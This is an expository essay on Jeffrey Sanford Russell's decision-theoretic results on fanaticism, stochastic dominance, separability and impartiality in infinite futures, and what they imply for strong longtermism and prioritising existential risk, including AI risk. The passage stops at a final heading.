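# What Jeffrey Sanford Russell's decision theory implies for longtermism and the priority of existential risk

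## The expected-value argument for putting the far future first

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future, over thousands or even millions of years, is one of the main moral priorities of the present. Strong longtermism is the bolder claim that, in today's most important decisions, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. Its defenders usually want much more spending on reducing existential risk, the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Some of them rank that work above interventions that would almost certainly save lives today.

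Jeffrey Sanford Russell, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, has used mathematical proof to test the principles behind this view. Four of his works matter most here: *Infinite Prospects* (2021), written with Yoaav Isaacs; *Problems for Impartiality* (2022), his Parfit Memorial Lecture for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford; *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2023); and *Paradoxes of infinite aggregation* (2024), written with Frank Hong. He writes "I don't know" about whether tiny chances of enormous value can outweigh any sure good. He thinks the principle that future people count equally might be false, but he is not confident that it is.

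### The argument, premise by premise

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) is the best-known statement of the case. Greaves and MacAskill first circulated the paper in 2019, revised it heavily in June 2021, and later included it in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025). By "the far future" they mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a century from now. In the 2021 version they claim that, in the most important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The 2019 version was blunter, in a line quoted in both Russell's lecture and *Eigenism* (2026): "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers."

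The argument begins with impartiality, the principle that a benefit to one person counts as much toward the overall good as the same benefit to an equally well-off person at any other place or time. Sparing a patient a year of pain does as much good now as it would for an equally well-off patient in the year 3000. The alternative is to discount benefits merely because they come later. Russell calculates that at a discount rate of 1% a year, a harm to 99 people today is as bad as the same harm to 100 people next year, but worse than the same harm to 2 million people in a thousand years or 40 billion in two thousand. There are decent reasons to discount money (later generations may be richer) and to give less weight to uncertain effects, but neither is a reason to consider a future person's pain less bad. Discounting for uncertainty that the probabilities already include would count it twice.

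The argument also depends on the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill put the total at 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, 10³⁶ if biological humans settle the Milky Way, and 10⁴⁵ if digital minds do. These figures are so many orders of magnitude apart that even small credences in the largest ones dominate the expected total. For example, a 0.01% credence in the biological Milky Way scenario adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they consider conservative. They repeat their calculations with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

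The argument would fail if the effects of present acts all faded with time. Greaves and MacAskill accept that many do, but they reply that the world has persistent states, conditions that tend to last for a very long time once they come about. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley 2021) compares the situation to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such state, and rule by an artificial superintelligence with bad goals might be another. Changing the odds of entering such a state changes the long-run future in a fairly predictable direction.

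The last step ranks options whose results are uncertain. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of £300 and a 99% chance of nothing. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the ticket, that is 0.01 × £300, or £3. Greaves and MacAskill measure the value of an outcome by total welfare and rank options by expected value. They argue that the case still holds under several changes to these assumptions, but they single out the treatment of very small probabilities as possibly essential.

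Their benchmark for near-term good is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with the following estimates of what $100 achieves, in lives or their equivalent.

| Use of $100 | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴ people) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Main estimate (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
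| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Reducing risk from artificial superintelligence | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

To get the AI figures, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would reduce that risk by at least 1%. The spending then lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a trillion for each $100. With 10¹⁴ future people at stake, each $100 saves at least 100 lives in expectation.

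On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only remaining opportunity in the table that beats bednets, since NASA has already done the survey. It also has the least supporting data. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide estimates for AI safety work, so they rely on expert judgment, which tends to put the chance of catastrophe at 1–10%. They also show that bednets would win if there were 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that risk, because $100 would then save 0.001 lives. They find that combination of numbers unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious.

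### "Better" and "ought"

So far the argument concerns which option is better overall, which may differ from what a person ought to do. Russell gives the case of a life-saving medicine that could go to his child or to someone else's. Perhaps he should give it to his own child because of his special relationship to her, but the result would be no better than if the other child got it. Impartiality concerns only how good the result is, so a parent's favouritism is not a counterexample to it. Russell's other principles also concern which options are better or worse, rather than what a person ought to do.

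Greaves and MacAskill make the same distinction and offer a separate argument for a duty. They argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition rules it out and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They hold that today's most important decisions meet those conditions. Greaves and colleagues illustrate the idea with a passer-by at a shallow pond, who need not ruin their clothes to fetch a child's football but must wade in if the child is drowning.

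This argument for the duty therefore depends on the ranking, because the stakes are high in the required sense only if far-future options are better by a huge margin.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Russell's 2023 paper discusses a calculation from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an early statement of the case for reducing existential risk. As Russell reports it, Bostrom's "most conservative" estimate suggests that cutting existential risk by one part in a million million million million (10⁻²⁴) would be better than directly saving a hundred thousand lives. This requires a future with more than 10²⁹ lives, because 10⁻²⁴ × 10²⁹ is 10⁵. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the same cut would be worth a single life, while on their figure for a biological Milky Way it would be worth a trillion. The calculation therefore needs a future in which humanity settles space on a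 grand scale, as Bostrom had in mind. He concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, but anyone who chose this tiny cut in risk over saving lives directly would let a hundred thousand people die and almost certainly achieve nothing by it.

Russell asks whether there is any limit to such trades. Fanaticism is the thesis that for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, some finite good is large enough that this chance of it is better than the sure good. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, one option saves a thousand lives for certain, and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The second option saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the first. A fanatic need not take this particular gamble, but must agree that some finite prize would be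 large enough at those odds, and at any longer odds.

Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value, and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, has to accept fanaticism. If a sure good has value *x* and a long shot succeeds with probability *p*, the long shot has the higher expected value whenever its prize is worth more than *x*/*p*. The reasoning combines a claim about value, that some outcomes are enormously good, with a claim about risk, that a tiny chance of such an outcome can justify a large sacrifice.

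A critic can reject either claim. Someone who discounts future lives exponentially may hold that no outcome is good enough to justify the worst of these trades. Someone else may grant that a galaxy of happy people would be immensely good but refuse to pursue it when its probability is tiny, perhaps by treating very small probabilities as zero. They could also adopt bounded utility, a measure of value for risky choice that approaches a ceiling, so that no outcome can outweigh everything else if its probability is small enough. Russell warns that the two claims cannot always be separated so neatly, because separating them requires a scale of value that is independent of how people weigh risks, and not every theory supplies one. He also notes that some arguments for fanaticism assume neither utilitarianism nor expected value, so giving up both is not guaranteed to avoid it.

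How much of this touches strong longtermism? Greaves and MacAskill added a section on the question in 2021, as the announcement *New Global Priorities Institute working papers* noted at the time. In it they call the worry "one of the most plausible ways" for their argument to fail, and describe research on non-fanatical decision theories as embryonic. The section does not cite Jeffrey Sanford Russell, whose first draft of *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) came out four months later, in October. (The Russell they cite on the dangers of AI is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist.)

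Part of their reply is that avoiding fanaticism may have consequences that are too implausible to accept. They borrow a series of gambles from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It starts with a sure good, and each further gamble has a very slightly lower chance of success and a much bigger prize. Anyone who accepts every step, and agrees that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, must prefer a minuscule chance of something colossal to the sure good. Refusing a step means holding that no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a very slight drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas argue that such timidity has other implausible results. For example, the ranking of options here can depend on what happens in parts of the universe that nobody here can affect.

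Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the relevant probabilities are small enough to count as fanatical. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. In their example, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They concede that individual donors face longer odds. If $10 billion lowers extinction risk by one part in 100,000, a $10,000 donation lowers it by one part in a hundred billion (the paper gives ten billion, apparently a slip), and people base few ordinary decisions on so small a chance. They are inclined to trust intuitions about what society should do and to distrust intuitions about very low probabilities. They conclude, "tentatively", that the argument stands.

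However, the comparison with helmets leaves out the chance that the future will be vast. The chance of averting the catastrophe is one in 100,000, but the size of the benefit also depends on how likely a vast future is. Greaves and MacAskill explain their low estimate of 10¹⁸ people as, for instance, a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity fills the Solar System. On that reading, nearly all the expected benefit of the $1 billion comes from an outcome with a probability of one in a hundred trillion. The reply works best on the restricted estimate, which doesn't include such an unlikely outcome, but on that estimate only the AI figures support new spending.

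### Stochastic dominance and the St. Petersburg gamble

Expected value requires a number for how good each outcome is, while stochastic dominance requires only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one prospect is better than another if rearranging its outcomes among equally likely states makes it sure to turn out better. Suppose a coin toss decides how many lives each of two rescue plans will save. Plan A saves 10 on heads and 20 on tails, while plan B saves 19 on heads and 9 on tails. Plan A is not sure to do better, because it does worse on heads. But heads and tails are equally likely, so swapping A's two results doesn't change its probability of saving 10 or 20 lives. After the swap, A saves 20 on heads against B's 19, and 10 on tails against B's 9, so A is better by stochastic dominance.

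The principle still gives verdicts in some cases where expected value breaks down. The classic example is the St. Petersburg gamble, which Russell states in terms of happy lives. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first flip, there will be 2 happy lives; on the second, 4; on the third, 8; and so on, doubling each time. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, halving each time. The expected number of lives is therefore

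(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The first thousand terms add up to 1,000, the first trillion add up to a trillion, and the sum eventually passes any finite number. Yet every possible result is finite, and the result is usually small. The gamble yields just 2 lives half the time, and the chance of more than a thousand is only 1 in 512. Ranking options by expected value still puts the gamble above a guaranteed trillion lives.

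Adding one happy life to every possible result makes the gamble plainly better. But the expected values of the original and new gambles both exceed every finite number, so comparing them cannot show which gamble is better. Stochastic dominance ranks the new gamble higher.

Estimates of the future population can have the same structure. Greaves and MacAskill remark that the largest scenario to which someone gives any credence tends to drive the expected total. Their list stops at 10⁴⁵ lives, and they need only a lower bound on the expected number. But if the list of ever-larger futures had no end, and the probabilities shrank no faster than the populations grew, the expected number of future people would have no finite value either. Russell uses infinite gambles to find out which principles about value and risk can be true together, and he does not think such cases are a reason to stop.

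## Russell's results on tiny chances of enormous value

Greaves and MacAskill defended their case partly by pointing to problems with refusing long shots. Russell first examines the main argument behind that defence. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that chance, and keeps making offers that multiply the prize by ten and cut the chance by a thousandth. Each swap seems worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for a number of years that takes 50,001 digits to write, it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner soon dies.

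Taking every swap amounts to fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The alternative is timidity, unless "better than" can fail to carry over along the chain, an idea that neither they nor Russell pursues. Timidity takes only one refusal somewhere in a very long chain, but Beckstead and Thomas use the example of a distant galaxy to show why even that makes events beyond anyone's reach matter.

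### The distant galaxy

Separability is the principle that which option is better does not depend on what happens in places and times the choice cannot affect, even when we are uncertain what happens there. Suppose a raffle draws a number from 1 to 100. A large project will create a million happy lives if the number is 99 or lower, and a small project will create a thousand if it is 100. The large project is plainly better, because it is more likely to succeed and does more good if it succeeds. Now suppose there is also a galaxy that nobody here can affect, where a thousand people will live happily if the number is 99 or lower.

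| Happy lives | Numbers 1–99 | Number 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large project | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Small project | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Large project and galaxy | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| Small project and galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Separability implies that the galaxy can't change the ranking, so a 99% chance of 1,001,000 happy lives is better than a thousand for certain. The same reasoning shows that a 98% chance of a still larger number of lives is better than the 99% chance. After 99 such steps, a 1% chance of some vast number is better than the original thousand. Steps of one in a million would take the chain down to a one-in-a-million chance, and smaller steps would take it lower still. Anyone who stops the chain has to say that the distant galaxy does affect the ranking.

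### The bonus coin

Russell replies that Separability cannot be true in general, at least if only the number of happy lives matters, because it contradicts stochastic dominance. He adapts a proof that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published in 2009 and Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics in 2021.

Let W be the St. Petersburg gamble, with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller, so they yield 1, 3, 7 and so on. By stochastic dominance, W is better than both. Let W + W, X + W and X + Y each stand for a pair of gambles, one nearby and the other in the distant galaxy. Since W is better than X, Separability makes W + W better than X + W. Since W is better than Y, Separability also makes X + W better than X + Y. So W + W is better than X + Y.

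Nothing so far specifies which results of X occur with which results of Y. Russell links them with one extra toss, the bonus coin. If it lands heads, X yields one life and Y yields one less than twice the result of W. If it lands tails, the two payoffs are swapped. X and Y each still have a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7.

| Bonus coin | First heads in W's sequence | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
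|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | Flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads | Flip 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails | Flip 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | Flip 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | Flip 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The last two columns agree in every row, no matter how many rows we add. Separability therefore implies that W + W is better than a combination that is certain to turn out exactly as well.

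The trick works only because the average is infinite. X's prizes are W's prizes with one life taken off each, so X's average should be one lower than W's. But the bonus coin puts X's average halfway between 1 and one less than twice W's average. That midpoint is W's average, and no finite average can be both equal to W's and one lower.

Seidenfeld and his co-authors concluded instead that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same outcomes may differ in value. Russell thinks this is untenable here, because it would make the choice of coins used to run the gamble morally important. He also writes that "if dominance reasoning is wrong, then I don't want to be right," and so he won't give up the idea that an option sure to turn out better is better.

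Russell does criticize how decision theorists usually state stochastic dominance, which is by comparing the chances that each option turns out at least as well as any given outcome. *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* shows that this test fails when some outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose good coffee alone and a calm room alone are incomparable. One café offers both two-thirds of the time and is shut the rest. Another offers both a third of the time, only good coffee a third of the time, and only a calm room a third of the time. The first café passes the usual test against the second, yet it may well be the worse choice if finding it shut would ruin the day. Numbers of happy lives are always comparable, so the problem doesn't affect the bonus-coin proof.

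### Two ways to repair the argument

One repair restricts Separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, a principle Russell calls Simple Separability. It is consistent with stochastic dominance, and it is enough for the distant-galaxy argument because the galaxy in each step has only two possible outcomes.

But it is unclear why we should believe Simple Separability. The reason for accepting Separability was that a galaxy nobody can affect should be irrelevant to choices made here, and that reason applies equally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas say that their complaint was only about the "particularly strange violations" of Separability that timidity brings. Russell accepts that these cases might still count against timidity. But he thinks that if a St. Petersburg gamble in another galaxy can affect the choice between W and X, we have much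 less reason to trust the intuition that distant events never matter. He leaves open whether Simple Separability is true.

The other repair keeps Separability in full and drops Compensation, the assumption that a large enough gain in one part of the universe can always offset a loss in another. Both the distant-galaxy argument and the bonus-coin proof need an assumption of this kind, because they move happy lives between galaxies without changing the total value. Suppose that each galaxy has a ceiling on its value, and that the value of the universe is the sum over galaxies. Discounting people by their distance is one way to get such a ceiling. Once a galaxy is near its ceiling, no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a large loss here. This view is odd but consistent. Fanaticism is false on it because total value has a ceiling too.

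Russell proves that full Separability rules out fanaticism, given stochastic dominance and some modest further assumptions. He also proves that Simple Separability implies fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance and Compensation. The intuition about distant galaxies therefore supports fanaticism if one accepts only the simple version of Separability, and counts against it if one accepts the full version.

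### Research in the Indus Valley

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, relies on a weaker principle, Background Independence, which holds that a known, unaffected fact about distant places or times makes no difference to which option is better. Rejecting it leads to a familiar problem. If the value of a population were its average welfare, for example, whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

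Suppose fanaticism is false, so that some safe option, say ten lives for certain, is never worse than a 1% chance of more lives, however many more. Wilkinson then adds uncertainty about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists understand less well than Egypt. For any target for the total value of the world, the safe option makes the difference to reaching it only if the total would otherwise fall short by ten lives or fewer. The gamble can make up a far bigger shortfall, but only 1% of the time. If the uncertainty about the Indus Valley is spread widely enough, the chance of falling short by ten lives or fewer is never more than 1% of the chance of falling short at all. With a big enough prize, the gamble is then more likely to reach any target. It is therefore better by stochastic dominance, even though it would not be better if the Indus Valley were left out.

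If years of excavation revealed exactly how well the Indus Valley did, the answer would be a known fact about the distant past. By Background Independence, the long shot would then be no better than the ten lives, whatever the answer was. The chooser can work this out before the excavation begins. So a person who rejects fanaticism must judge the long shot better while knowing that any discovery would reverse the judgment. Wilkinson finds that more absurd than fanaticism.

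His last step uses what Russell calls Negative Reflection, the principle that if one option would not be better than another no matter what one learned, it is not better now. Positive Reflection is the matching principle for "at least as good". Russell proves that either principle, combined with stochastic dominance, makes fanaticism false, even though both sound like common sense. The premises of the Indus Valley argument therefore contradict one another.

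### Lin's trip to Long Beach

The proof starts from the fact that a fanatic can always construct a gamble like the St. Petersburg gamble. Given any prize, there is a second prize so good that a quarter chance of it beats getting the first for certain, then a third so good that an eighth chance of it beats getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble over all these prizes, with those chances, is better than any prize it could yield.

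Russell and Isaacs (2020), in a draft of *Infinite Prospects*, illustrate the problem with the story of Lin, who values every extra dollar equally. Lin owns a St. Petersburg ticket that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 to swap it for another St. Petersburg ticket, played with a different coin. The round trip costs $50. Because the two tickets have the same probabilities, the swap would leave her $50 ahead, so she makes the trip.

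Before swapping, she checks her phone and learns that the other coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, so that ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still unplayed and is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she won't trade it for $116. She goes home with the ticket she started with, $50 poorer. Every possible result on the other ticket is a finite sum, so she would have refused the swap whatever the result. Swapping was better before she knew the result, even though it was certain not to be better once she knew it. This violates Negative Reflection.

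Lin could have foreseen this and stayed at home. But Russell and Isaacs change the story so that her foresight loses her money. This time the other ticket's owner will come to Lin, tell her the result of her own ticket, and offer to swap if she pays $100. She knows that she would accept whatever the result was, because it would be finite. Before hearing the result, though, she thinks the swap is a bad deal, so she pays $50 to prevent the visit. She would have been better off hearing the result and keeping her ticket.

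These stories support a more general defence of Reflection. Suppose someone can take an offer, leave it, or wait for more information and take it only if taking it then looks at least as good as leaving it. Waiting seems at least as good as the other two plans, because it uses more information. But if Positive Reflection fails, taking the offer may look at least as good whatever the person learns, even though leaving it is better now. Waiting then amounts to taking the offer, so it is worse than leaving it. Russell and Isaacs also borrow an example about a friend with the same values and initial beliefs, who has since learned more but can only give advice. It seems obvious that one should follow the friend's advice, yet Lin would not.

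Negative Reflection has a separate weakness. Suppose a mountain hike and a moving one-person show are incomparable, and adding a free sticker to either would not make it better than the other. One plan is to hike and get a sticker on heads, and see the show on tails. Another is to see the show on heads and hike on tails. The plan with the sticker is better by stochastic dominance, because the coin is fair and swapping the heads and tails outcomes doesn't change their probabilities. But it isn't better given either heads or tails, so by Negative Reflection it isn't better at all. A fanatic who believes in incomparable outcomes therefore has an independent reason to reject Negative Reflection. The objection to fanaticism still stands, though, because the example doesn't conflict with Positive Reflection, which also rules fanaticism out.

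### Questions with finitely many answers

Lin's trouble came from a question with infinitely many possible answers. A fanatic could restrict Reflection to questions with finitely many answers, such as whether it will rain. This restricted version is roughly the Sure Thing Principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made central to decision theory in 1954, and it is consistent with fanaticism.

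It also provides a new argument for a form of fanaticism. Russell proves that the Sure Thing Principle and Background Independence, with some further assumptions, imply that at least one of positive and negative fanaticism is true. Positive fanaticism is the thesis about goods discussed so far. Negative fanaticism says that for any sure finite loss and any probability above zero, there is a finite loss so bad that facing it with that probability is worse than the sure loss. The further assumptions are that prospects with the same probabilities are equally good, that Compensation holds for losses as well as gains, and that a fair coin toss between a good outcome and a bad one is always good, bad or neutral.

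An example shows why it is hard to avoid both. Suppose each extra happy life counts for half as much as the one before, so that *n* happy lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. Utility rises from −1 towards 0 without reaching it, which rules out positive fanaticism. One happy life for certain is then better than a coin toss between none and two. By Background Independence, the ranking must stay the same if every outcome is one life worse, so no lives for certain must be better than a coin toss between one unhappy life and one happy one. Repeating this step extends the same curve downwards without limit. Ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024, and twenty have about −1 million. Utility therefore has an upper bound but no lower bound, so a tiny risk of enough misery is worse than any given loss.

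Russell and Isaacs doubt that it is reasonable to accept Reflection for finitely many answers but reject it for infinitely many. Someone about to look out of the window has no finite list of what they might see, and the arguments from regret and the value of information apply just as well when there are infinitely many answers. Some philosophers reply that a person's earlier and later selves are like two players in a game, so neither is irrational even if their combined moves lose money. But that reply would also undermine the same arguments for the Sure Thing Principle.

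Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, agrees that full Separability must be rejected and that Reflection over infinitely many answers conflicts with fanaticism, but he restricts Separability differently. He finds Simple Separability too weak because it would still allow today's choices to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St. Petersburg game. He would instead apply Separability whenever the distant events are statistically independent of the options. This covers the Indus Valley case but not W, X and Y, which share the same coins. Together with stochastic dominance, his principle implies fanaticism and nearly all the verdicts of expected value, leaving almost no room for caution about risk.

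Wilkinson justifies the principle partly on the grounds that it keeps as much of the original intuition as it can without contradicting stochastic dominance. He also looks for a weaker form of Reflection for cases where every possible answer leaves the same two options, shifted by a constant amount. Independence does seem a better criterion than the number of outcomes, because it fits the thought that distant events have nothing to do with the choice. But the principle doesn't help Lin, because her two tickets are already independent, and a fanatic who adopts it will still pay for a swap that they are certain to refuse.

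### Infinite value and the consistent positions

Standard decision theory satisfies Reflection by bounding utility. Russell and Isaacs still allow infinite value, however. They describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She prefers the slightest increase in her chance of the aquarium to any chance of the park, and her preferences satisfy Reflection. Reflection excludes an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. A person can therefore reject fanaticism about finite goods and still stake everything on a tiny chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas point out that fanaticism about finite goods leads to the same gamble, because if a tiny chance of some finite prize beats a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must beat it too.

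Russell and Isaacs are uneasy about their own conclusion, writing, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think." They borrow the example of Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, provided the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem perfectly sensible, but they lead to the same losses as Lin's.

Russell instead compares theories by which principles they can keep. Expected value theory with unbounded utility was attractive partly because it came with clean, general principles. But once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, it must give up Separability and Reflection, while theories with bounded utility can keep Reflection, and one version can keep both. Russell finds all the options strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any. The main options appear below, including the philosopher Christian Tarsney's proposal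 to rank prospects by stochastic dominance alone.

| Position | Is fanaticism true? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility for each region, added together | No | Compensation: a region can run out of room for more value |
| Bounded utility for the universe's total value | No | Separability and Background Independence: known facts about distant places can change which option is better |
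| Expected value with no ceiling | Yes | Separability and Reflection, except in restricted forms |
| Risk-weighted theories, or discounting of small probabilities | Open | Reflection and the Sure Thing Principle: learning more can make a choice worse even in simple cases |
| Stochastic dominance alone | No, but a long shot is not worse than a safe option either | Separability and many comparisons between risky options |

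## Whether everyone can count equally in an infinite future

Discounting people by their distance is odd, but it lets someone keep both Separability and Reflection. Russell takes the idea more seriously in his Parfit Memorial Lecture, where he tests the opposing principle, impartiality, in futures that never end and finds three problems with it.

Russell isn't sure whether infinite ethics is a pointless distraction or the most important thing in the world, and he thinks this uncertainty is reason enough to check. The future might be endless, either because there is an afterlife or because people learn to make pocket universes whose inhabitants make more of them. Neither has to be likely, because the problems arise at any probability above zero. Unrealistic cases can also help test moral principles. Russell finds it useful to imagine a child drowning in a pond, for example, though he has never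 come across one.

Some of the problems occur even if the future is sure to end, provided nobody knows when. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) how easily an infinity can arise. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year, and that risk is equally likely to be anything between zero and 1%. Humanity will die out eventually, but its expected lifespan is infinite, because the lowest risks would let it last so long.

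### Two planets and a hazard

In Russell's first case, a disaster has produced hazardous matter that threatens two planets, Alderaan and Bespin. It will decay at some unknown time, and the later it decays, the more generations will suffer. We can leave it alone or bury it. Burying it spares one planet, chosen by a coin toss, but the suffering on the other planet starts later and lasts longer. Every generation on each planet has the same number of people.

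| When the matter decays | Probability | Who suffers if we leave it | Who suffers if we bury it | Generations that suffer, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1/3 | Generation 1 on both planets | Generations 2–3 on one planet | 2 |
| Stage 2 | 2/9 | Generations 2–3 on both planets | Generations 4–7 on one planet | 4 |
| Stage 3 | 4/27 | Generations 4–7 on both planets | Generations 8–15 on one planet | 8 |

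The pattern continues forever, with each stage two-thirds as likely as the one before. Whenever the matter decays, the same number of people suffer whether or not we buried it. If everyone counts equally, burying it is sure to turn out exactly as well as leaving it. A dominance principle then implies that burying it is no better.

But we can also consider the people one at a time. If we bury the matter, any given person in generation 2 suffers only if it decays at stage 1 and the coin toss goes against their planet. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.

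| Generation | Each person's risk if we leave it | Each person's risk if we bury it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 4–7 | 4/27 | 1/9 |
| 8–15 | 8/81 | 2/27 |

Burying the matter removes the first generation's risk and cuts everyone else's by a quarter. By the Pareto principle, an option that gives everyone a better prospect is better overall, so we should judge it better to bury the matter. Impartiality, dominance and the Pareto principle therefore can't all be true.

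The case works only if the stages never end. If there were a last stage, burying the matter would shift the suffering it causes to later people who would otherwise have been safe, raising their risk. With endless stages, there is always a later generation whose risk was already high enough that the shift does not raise it.

Russell considers this an especially hard problem for utilitarians. An influential argument for utilitarianism relies on these same principles. The economist John Harsanyi devised the argument, and the philosopher John Broome has defended it.

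### Beyond utilitarianism

Hong and Russell (2024) show in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* that giving up utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the conflict. They imagine a hotel with infinitely many guests, split into two teams. Each team has a first cohort of 2 people, a second of 16, a third of 512 and so on. The hotel gives out cakes by flipping a coin until it lands heads. In the first game, a separate toss picks a team, and if heads first comes up on the third flip, that team's third cohort gets cakes. In the second game, both teams can win, but the winning cohort is one lower, so if heads first comes up on the third flip, both second cohorts get cakes, and if it comes up on the first flip, no one does.

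Each guest's chance of a cake is the same in both games: 1/4 in the first cohort, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third. By the Pareto principle, the games are equally good. Yet the first game always produces more cakes. If heads comes up on the first, second or third flip, the first game produces 2, 16 or 512 cakes, while the second game produces none, 4 or 32.

Hong and Russell then prove a general result that doesn't involve counting cakes or measuring welfare in numbers. Besides dominance and the Pareto principle, it needs two assumptions. The first is a version of Compensation for people, on which large enough gains to some finite group can make up for any loss to another. The second is that if someone loses a chance of a benefit, an equal or larger chance of some benefit, perhaps a much bigger one, can make up for it.

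Many critics of utilitarianism accept both. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, are committed to the first, and so are many people who think it matters most that everyone has enough. The first is also compatible with valuing equality, and with denying that entertainment for millions could justify one person's agony. The second holds on standard theories of risk aversion and on most theories that ignore small probabilities.

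Some people answer arguments about tiny probabilities by rounding those probabilities down to zero, but they face a similar conflict even in a finite world. Suppose they ignore one-in-a-million chances, and a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake. On this view, no ticket is worth anything to its holder, so by the Pareto principle the lottery is no better than giving out nothing, even though someone is certain to get a cake.

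Consistency requires giving up at least one of the four principles. Hong and Russell keep dominance, because it seems to them that a theory is "changing the subject" if it misranks options when we already know which will turn out better. They consider the other three responses radical and don't endorse any of them.

One option is to ignore sufficiently weird sequences of coin flips, which means denying the assumption about chances. A small chance of one cake would then be better for a guest at the cut-off than twice that chance of a hundred cakes.

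Another option is to drop the Pareto principle, perhaps because the pattern of good and bad lives matters and who lives them does not. Suppose there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, including the negative ones. If everyone moves up a level, everyone is better off, but the pattern stays the same. A more modest view keeps the principle for actual outcomes and drops it only for risks, but then it is unclear when lowering everyone's risk of harm is an improvement.

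The remaining option is to deny that gains to some people can always make up for losses to others. This means either counting some people for less than others or holding that hardly any such trade is an improvement. On the second view, rescuing a drowning child would not make the world better if it muddied the rescuer's shoes.

### One decision for each planet

In Russell's second problem, each planet has its own hazardous matter and its own decision about whether to bury it. On Alderaan, burying the matter gives the planet an even chance of escaping and makes every possible length of suffering there less likely, so burying it is better by stochastic dominance. The same is true on Bespin. Applying Separability twice then implies that burying the matter on both planets is better than burying it on neither. But if exactly one planet escapes each time, just as many people suffer as if neither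 had buried it. This is the same contradiction between Separability and stochastic dominance that the St. Petersburg gambles produced.

Neither planet affects the other, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by harming the other. Philosophers working on infinite ethics often try to work out what is best for the part of the universe we can affect and set the rest aside. Without Separability, that strategy also becomes suspect.

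### Any chance of an infinite good

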